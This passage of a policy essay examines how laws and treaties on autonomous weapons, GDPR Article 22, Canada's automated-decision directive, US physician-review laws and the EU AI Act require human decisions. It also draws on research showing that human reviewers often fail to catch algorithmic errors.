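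The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it at the end. Negotiators removed the reference to ethical considerations and limited the report to the laws of war, where earlier drafts had covered international law in general. The narrower legal scope may matter more for dignity, because lawyers who argue from dignity rely mainly on human rights law, including the African Charter. Negotiators are unlikely to have added a reference to dignity in the same week that they removed the one to ethics.

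The position of the word "human" also caused trouble. A few days before the vote, a speech printed in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged governments to attach the word to both "judgment" and "control". According to automatic transcripts by the United Nations, Turkey's delegate and the chair both used the phrase "control and human judgment" that month. Read strictly, this phrase requires human judgment but not human control. Human Rights Watch reads the final report as requiring human control, so the difference may not matter, but a government that wanted a loophole could try to use it.

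The rule's scope also depends on how the weapons are defined. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, explains that the report covers any combination of weapons and components "capable of" finding and attacking a target with lethal results and without an operator's intervention. In a network of sensors and launchers, the part that picks the target may change from one attack to the next. Sari suggests that, read literally, the definition could include equipment that is not a weapon. The chair told delegates that a system still counts if it chooses for itself within a category of targets, as opposed to a specific group that the attackers have picked out, such as a particular formation. Heyns would probably accept that distinction, since he would allow a robot to kill a commander whom a human had identified.

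Even the organisations most sympathetic to dignity argued mainly from the laws of war. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, the rule dignity would support most directly. The paper mentions ethical concerns in general terms but not dignity. The ICRC's main reason is that it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons would not seriously risk breaking the law, for instance by killing soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces and armed groups might acquire them.

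The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, which gives diplomats a kind of precedent that Rosert and Sauer's direct appeal to dignity lacks. But the proposal shares the weakness that Rosert and Sauer saw in the landmine model, because an army whose system reliably recognised surrender could answer the ICRC's main reason for the ban, though not its worries about police and armed groups.

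The paper is better evidence of what the Red Cross thought diplomats would accept than of what it finds persuasive itself. The Red Cross was writing for a forum about the laws of war and, with a week of negotiations left, wanted to save as much of the draft as possible. We shouldn't conclude that it has stopped believing in the dignity argument.

### Votes in New York and consensus in Geneva

In the UN General Assembly, where Rosert and Sauer expected dignity to do better, a majority is enough. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and has returned to the subject each year since. These are the votes in the full Assembly on the first three resolutions:

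| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

For 2026, the campaign's own count is in the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These majorities are large, but they are a weak test of the dignity argument. The 2023 resolution lists concerns from "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives", and a government could vote for it because of any of them. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and did not ban anything. India voted against it, explaining that the weapons convention was the right place for the discussion, which does not show whether India wants humans to control weapons.

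The American votes are a better clue to what moves governments. The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and against the one in 2025. The broad concerns in the texts had changed little, but the country had a new president, so the stated reasons probably did not decide its vote.

A growing number of states in Geneva support a more demanding step, which is to negotiate from the rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and over 70 did a year later. Human Rights Watch puts the final number at 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority. The 76 are about two fifths of all states, which is more than the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point.

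Support grew while the draft rested on accountability and the laws of war, but other events could also explain the growth. In the same period, armies were using more autonomy in Ukraine and elsewhere, and the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for starting negotiations was approaching. Most of the growth came before the final cuts, while the draft still mentioned ethical considerations, so those words evidently did not put off the 70 or so states that supported it. Negotiators removed them to satisfy a few governments whose consent the group needed, and those governments still opposed a binding treaty afterwards.

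A count of governments that endorse human control would include both Turkey and Russia, though each limited what it was accepting. Before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said she was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the words about control and human judgment set no new legal standard and did not require constant human control. She added that the text should not be a step towards a binding treaty. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control an important part of complying with the laws of war. But it wanted each state to decide what form that control should take, saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

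Demands for new law appear to rest more on accountability than on the other norms. In den Bosch told Reuters in March, in a report that ThePrint carried, that some states want new rules to close what they see as accountability gaps, because existing law places duties on states and people but not on machines. Russia and the United States reply that existing law is enough. Both sides can agree that accountability must not pass to machines, but they disagree about whether preventing this requires new law, and a general appeal to accountability can't settle that.

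The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. On 21 November the meeting agreed to spend up to two more years working out a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

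Support falls quickly as the commitment grows. More than 160 states voted for a General Assembly resolution, about 100 support binding rules, and 76 support opening negotiations on the available text. These figures come from different forums and aren't strictly comparable. Some of the 100 may have disliked the draft, as Austria did when it complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute. But the drop is large enough that a vote for a resolution should not count as acceptance of a rule.

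Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention without the main military powers, as opponents of landmines did. Austria would rather complete the negotiations within the convention, and Russia calls discussion in any other forum counterproductive. A separate treaty could include dignity because the governments that cut the reference to ethics would not take part, but it would bind few of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

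### UNESCO, the Council of Europe and nuclear weapons

Three texts from outside the weapons talks give other reasons for human control, or none at all.

In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its first value is respect for human rights and dignity. The Recommendation also says that people who interact with AI systems should never be "objectified", which is close to Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. This is the official text most likely to support human authority on the basis of dignity.

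The recommendation's clearest rule about who decides comes later, under the heading of human oversight, where governments agreed that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". They also agreed there that states should always be able to attribute responsibility to a person or a legal entity, and that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability. In another passage, on keeping the use of AI proportionate, they asked for a final human determination where a decision is hard to reverse. The recommendation puts dignity first, but its case for human deciders rests mainly on accountability and the danger of irreversible mistakes. Its drafters may have thought the link to dignity too obvious to spell out.

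The rule begins with "as a rule", which allows exceptions, and a UNESCO recommendation is not binding. Russia joined in adopting it and has since opposed new restrictions on weapons that could make such decisions in war. Russia could argue that the recommendation wasn't written for war, or that it promised only some form of human control.

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel signed on the first day. Unlike the UNESCO text, the convention binds states that ratify it. Article 7 requires parties to take measures "to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" in activities involving AI. Article 9 requires measures on accountability, and Articles 14 and 15 require remedies and procedural safeguards for people whose rights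 an AI system significantly affects.

None of these articles reserves a decision for a human. The convention's explanatory report comes nearest. It gives human oversight, including review before or after the decision, as an example of a possible procedural guarantee where an AI system makes or substantially informs a decision that affects human rights. The drafters thus connected human involvement most clearly to due process, though weakly. A government can comply with the article on dignity without putting a human in charge of any particular decision. The convention also leaves out national defence, where people most often invoke dignity against machines.

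In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the strongest form of the human-authority norm, applied to one decision. The standard is human control, rather than a later review or an appropriate level of judgement. The statement doesn't mention dignity, hearings or accountability. The closest thing to a reason is a separate sentence in which the two leaders stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully.

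The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022 to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands, also without relying on an older humanitarian norm. This counts against the view that a norm of human authority over AI must be grafted onto an older one, but the case is unusual because presidents have a strong interest in keeping that decision for themselves. Like the 1899 declaration on gas, the promise also required governments to give up little, since none of them was known to want a machine to make the decision, and nobody can check whether they keep it.

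The stricter rules in these texts seem to go with narrower subjects. Two presidents could make a promise without exceptions about a single decision they wanted to keep for themselves anyway, while 193 governments writing about every use of AI had to leave room for exceptions. This difference in scope explains the differences in strength at least as well as the choice of norm does, but with only three texts it is hard to be sure of either explanation.

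None of the three reserves decisions about budgets or legislation for humans. The Council of Europe's convention does require parties to protect democratic institutions and processes, which comes closer to covering collective decisions than anything in the weapons talks. But a parliament that let an AI system draft its budget could still claim to comply if its members voted on the result.

### Counting principles in AI ethics documents

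Governments, companies and campaign groups have also published hundreds of lists of principles for AI, and researchers have surveyed their contents. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) grouped the contents of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) covered 200.

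| | Dignity | Accountability | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | 15% | 71%, as "responsibility" | no separate category |
| Fjeld and colleagues (36 documents) | no separate theme | 97% | 69% |
| Corrêa and colleagues (200 documents) | combined with human rights | 67%, with liability | no separate category |

Accountability was far more common than dignity in the one study that counted both. In the largest study, accountability was among the five most frequent principles, but the combined category of dignity and human rights was not. The three teams chose their documents and drew their categories differently, so the apparent fall from 97 to 67 per cent does not show a trend. Fjeld and colleagues, for instance, counted the ability to appeal under accountability, although it belongs at least as much to due process. Their theme of human control is also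 so broad that a document could count towards it by promising human review of an automated decision on request.

These figures show advocates which words are already in circulation, but they can't show that anyone used accountability as the reason for human control. In Fjeld and colleagues' sample of 36 documents, the percentages work out at 35 that mention accountability and 25 that mention human control. At least 24 of those 25 must therefore mention accountability, but so must at least 10 of the 11 that don't mention human control. The overlap doesn't establish a connection between the two, because almost every document mentions accountability.

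To find grafts, researchers would have to read each passage on human control and record any reason given for it. The guiding principle with the word "since" would count as a graft onto accountability. UNESCO's rule on life and death would be harder to code, and two careful readers might disagree about it. Researchers would also need to check who wrote each document. In Jobin and colleagues' collection, most came from richer countries, and none came from an African or Latin American country acting on its own. This omission is especially serious for dignity because of its place in the African Charter. The collection also includes many companies' lists of principles, and a company can list accountability on its website without giving anyone the power to hold it to account.

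## How laws that require a human decision have worked

Some governments have gone beyond listing principles and passed laws that require a human to make certain decisions. The oldest dates from 1978, so we can see whether the requirement spread, was enforced and survived later amendments. Europe's data protection rules grew mainly out of concern for dignity. Canada's directive for federal agencies draws on due process, and several American states rely on accountability when they require a doctor to make the decision to refuse insurance cover. There is much more evidence that humans take part in these procedures than that their involvement changes the outcome.

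### France's 1978 law and its descendants

In March 1974 *Le Monde* reported that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identification number, in a project called SAFARI. The scandal led to a data protection law in January 1978. It required that computing serve every citizen and not harm "human identity", human rights or privacy. The law barred courts from basing any judgment about a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Government offices and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

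Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, contrasts this European tradition with the American one. European lawmakers wanted a human in the loop to protect the dignity of the person whose data the computer processed, while American lawmakers tended to welcome automation as fair and objective. The norm of equal treatment therefore already favored automation in the United States, where credit rules from the 1970s, for example, let a statistically sound scoring system use an applicant's age in ways that a loan officer may not.

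The French idea reached the rest of the EU through Article 15 of the 1995 data protection directive. The article gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated them on matters such as performance at work or creditworthiness. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised.

Dignity was only one of the reasons for Article 15. When the European Commission first proposed the rule in 1990, it wrote that people should be able to take part in decisions that matter to them, an idea close to the right to be heard. In 1992 it added that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to a computer's seemingly objective result and abdicate responsibility. But the article applied only where no person was involved in the decision, so it did not cover people who deferred to a computer.

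Courts and regulators hardly used it. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a woman's complaint about her credit score and reasoned that scoring was not an automated decision if somebody at the bank still made the final choice.

The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and kept most of the rule as Article 22. Other countries copied it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents, 20 of which restrict "solely" automated decisions. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default. Bahrain, Brazil, Québec and Uganda allow them but require protections for the people affected.

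The rule has roots in dignity and has spread widely, but its spread is weak evidence that anyone adopted it for the sake of dignity. The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it considers inadequate, so a government that wanted its companies to trade with Europe had a good reason to copy the GDPR, whatever it thought of Article 22.

### How courts have enforced Article 22

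The EU's Court of Justice first ruled on Article 22 in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to turn to, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the lender couldn't explain the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

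The ruling closed the loophole the German court had left open in 2014, though mainly to prevent a gap in legal protection rather than because scoring treats people as objects. It didn't require lenders to put a human in charge. A lender can avoid the prohibition by giving real weight to other information, and outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

Earlier that year, in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had looked more closely at the role of human reviewers. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. Placing the burden of proof on Uber mattered because the drivers could hardly have shown how its employees reviewed the cases.

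In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the 2025 case on the right to an explanation, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice said the customer must be able to understand which data the company used and how, so a complicated formula is not enough. It may also help to tell her how different data would have changed the result. That is close to what Stewart proposes. If the company claims trade secrets, a court or regulator must see the material and weigh both sides' interests. Under these rules, no human has to consider her case unless she asks.

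### What happened when governments wanted to automate

France loosened its own rule in 2018 so that public offices could make some individual decisions entirely by algorithm. The Constitutional Council accepted the change on conditions. An office must be able to explain how its algorithm works, and it can't decide an appeal by algorithm alone. It also can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the office's control. This last condition could exclude a good deal of machine learning. It rests on the idea that an office must control what it uses, which is closer to accountability than to dignity. Courts are still banned from judging people's behaviour by automated profiles.

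Brazil's data protection law of 2018 gave people the right to have a natural person review an automated decision. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, particularly those of start-ups. Brazilians still have a right to a review, but a machine can carry it out.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act in effect replaced a rule against machine decisions, which had gaps, with a right of review. Organisations may now make significant decisions entirely by machine in most circumstances, but they must tell people about those decisions, let them put their case and contest the result, and provide a human to intervene on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

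The act did tighten the definition of a solely automated decision to one with no "meaningful human involvement", so the rules still apply when an official merely approves results. According to Green, the British data protection regulator had already said much the same in guidance. But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a future government could set the standard low.

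The EU has come close to a similar change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new version would have listed the conditions under which companies and public bodies may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The current Article 22 lets a company automate a decision when this is "necessary" for a contract, which arguably rules out any decision a human could make just as well. Under the new version, according to the Commission's explanation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a company could have automated a decision even if it "could also be taken by a human". A human could make practically any of these decisions, so the necessity requirement would have done little to keep humans involved.

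EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandoned the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have had doubts too, because the draft they discussed in February 2026 dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports changes on AI training, cookies and security incidents but mentions none to Article 22. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. For now, Article 22 remains unchanged.

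### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Treasury Board issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. Its stated aims include procedural fairness, and it asks for more procedure when a decision matters more to the person affected, as the Supreme Court of Canada had done for officials in *Baker* (1999). A department answers a long questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system at one of four levels. These were the main requirements in the original version:

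| Level | Likely effects | Who makes the final decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Slight, brief and reversible | The system may | General, for common results |
| II | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | The system may | On request, after a refusal |
| III | High, ongoing, hard to reverse | A human must | With every refusal |
| IV | Very high, permanent, irreversible | A human must | With every refusal |

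At levels III and IV, the top two, the process must also include specific points where humans can intervene before the final decision. The directive covers systems that only recommend a decision as well as those that make it, so a department can't avoid the requirements by having someone approve the output. The Treasury Board has revised the directive several times but has kept the requirement for a human decision-maker at those two levels.

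The weak point is that departments assess their own systems, and a department that scores its system at level II doesn't need to involve a human. The immigration department gave that score to its system for sorting visitor visa applications, but still designed it so that the system can find applicants eligible and only officers can refuse them. This division is sensible because due process mostly protects people from losing something, and applicants who are approved don't need a hearing.

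Enforcement is also weak. The directive is an internal government policy, so a refused applicant can't simply sue under it and has to rely on general administrative law. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant for a work permit complained about Chinook, software that immigration officers use to process applications in bulk. The Federal Court answered that an officer had made the decision and that the use of software was irrelevant to whether the procedure was fair. The Amsterdam court had asked what the human reviewers did, but the Federal Court asked nothing further once it found that an officer had decided.

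### Doctors who sign insurance denials

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a computer system to pick out treatments that did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and that company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the system was simple software that sped up payment, and that most of the claims were for inexpensive tests patients had already received. Many states' insurance rules already required a doctor to review this kind of refusal, and the signatures indicated that a doctor had done so.

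California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. The law bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that, and they must consider the patient's own records and circumstances. Insurers may still approve treatment automatically. The law ties each refusal to a person who could lose their licence, which most accountability rules do not do.

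At least four other states had passed comparable laws by the end of 2025: Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a refusal, which recreates the problem with Article 22. Arizona has a better rule, which requires the insurer's medical director to review the refusal personally and exercise independent judgment. But neither Arizona's law nor California's sets a minimum time per case. A regulator would have to examine an insurer's records to learn whether doctors were still deciding in seconds.

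The doctors could also become what Elish calls moral crumple zones, since their employer decides how many files they review in a day. In January 2026 the federal government began testing AI in six states to screen certain treatments under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Clinicians must also make the refusals there, but the contractors that employ them receive a share of the money the refusals save.

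Unlike California, which reserves a decision for doctors indefinitely, Utah treats the doctor as a safeguard to phase out as evidence comes in. Becker's Hospital Review reported that in October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. Physicians approve each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

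The amount of evidence is modest. If physicians found no bad prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases, at 95 per cent confidence). If they found none among the first 500, it could be as high as 0.6 per cent. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but physicians could easily miss a rare and fatal error with a stronger drug. The calculation also assumes that physicians spot every bad prescription they review.

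Utah's scheme reduces human authority as the machine's record improves. SB 1120 does not, but its supporters argued largely from wrongful refusals, so an insurer with a very accurate system could use the same argument to ask for an exemption.

### The oversight duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in welfare, credit scoring, hiring, policing and asylum. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

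Neither article generally reserves a decision for a human. The closest provision requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, and governments can waive this for the police and border authorities. Article 14 would not stop a welfare office from letting a system decide every claim while a trained official monitored it. The article's stated purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the case for oversight weakens as a system becomes safer.

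Nobody yet knows how the duty works in practice, because it does not apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but on 7 May EU negotiators reached a provisional deal to amend the act, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the postponement has been in force since July. The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as welfare and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards, guidance and the setting up of national authorities. This reflects poor preparation more than a rejection of human oversight. Still, lawmakers required oversight to be effective before anyone had worked out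 how a company could show that it was.

### Whether reviewers find the mistakes

All of these laws assume that a person reviewing a machine's decision can tell whether it is wrong. Green compared that assumption with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do this reliably.

Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions did worst in his review. They don't apply to most of the systems that cause public outcry, because a human already makes the final decision in those systems. Another 14 of his 41 documents emphasise human discretion. People use that discretion, but often badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.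 The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the term.

The evidence about the police is better than the evidence about judges, because a face either matches or doesn't, while a judge who detains someone may have a good reason that the score leaves out. The racial difference, however, is much harder to justify.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that the law already strongly influences whether humans stay in the loop, often with bad results. They warn policymakers against adding a human to fix a machine's faults without working out what that human is supposed to do. The human needs different things under each of the established norms. Someone there to catch errors needs information the machine didn't have, someone there out of respect for the claimant needs time to listen, and someone who will answer for the result needs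 the power to change it. A law that only requires "a human" may provide none of these. Jones makes a related criticism, that laws aimed at automation itself neglect how much people and machines depend on each other.

Experiments since Green's review have mostly supported him. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, studied 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were about as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates using AI recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased by race, participants followed them about 90 per cent of the time.

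Training may not solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. Those who saw correct advice from a language model scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic cases. Those who saw advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3 per cent, although they were free to ignore it. The study was small and used written cases, but its participants were similar to the people SB 1120 relies on.

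Reviewers could catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as the machine improves. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images for a target object. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. If the same happens with files, an official who reviews a very accurate system will miss a larger share of its few mistakes. The worked example on benefits in the discussion of due process assumed that reviewers would keep catching 40 per cent of errors as the machine improved, which looks too high.

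Some reviewers do better. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm that scores reports of child neglect to help staff decide which to investigate. For a time, a fault made it miscalculate some of the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. Staff had other information, including what the caller had told them and the family's history, and their supervisors could override the algorithm. HMRC's staff had much less information in the Child Benefit enquiries made without the payroll check.

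No single norm explains why some reviews amounted to more than a signature. The Allegheny staff were not acting under a law like Article 22 or SB 1120. Canada's visa officers keep the power to refuse because the department designed its system that way, not because level II required it. Uber lost under a law rooted in dignity, but only because a court demanded evidence of what the reviewers did. The reviewers' information and authority, along with outside scrutiny, seem to matter more than the principle a legislature had in mind.

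Outside scrutiny is difficult because the rate at which reviewers agree with a machine is a poor measure of how well they check its decisions. If a system wrongly refuses 100 of 10,000 claims, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99 per cent of its decisions, and one who never opens a file will approve 100 per cent. Airports have a better method, which is to insert false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record how many the screeners catch. A benefits office or an insurer could do the same with invented files, but none of the laws described here specifically requires it.

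Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it justify that use in writing, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and wait for public review and approval. The people who choose the system would then be accountable for the reviewer's failures as well as the machine's. The process would be slow, and a legislature keen to save money might approve whatever it received. But it would have required the London police to show that officers could tell a good match from a bad one before they relied on the cameras.
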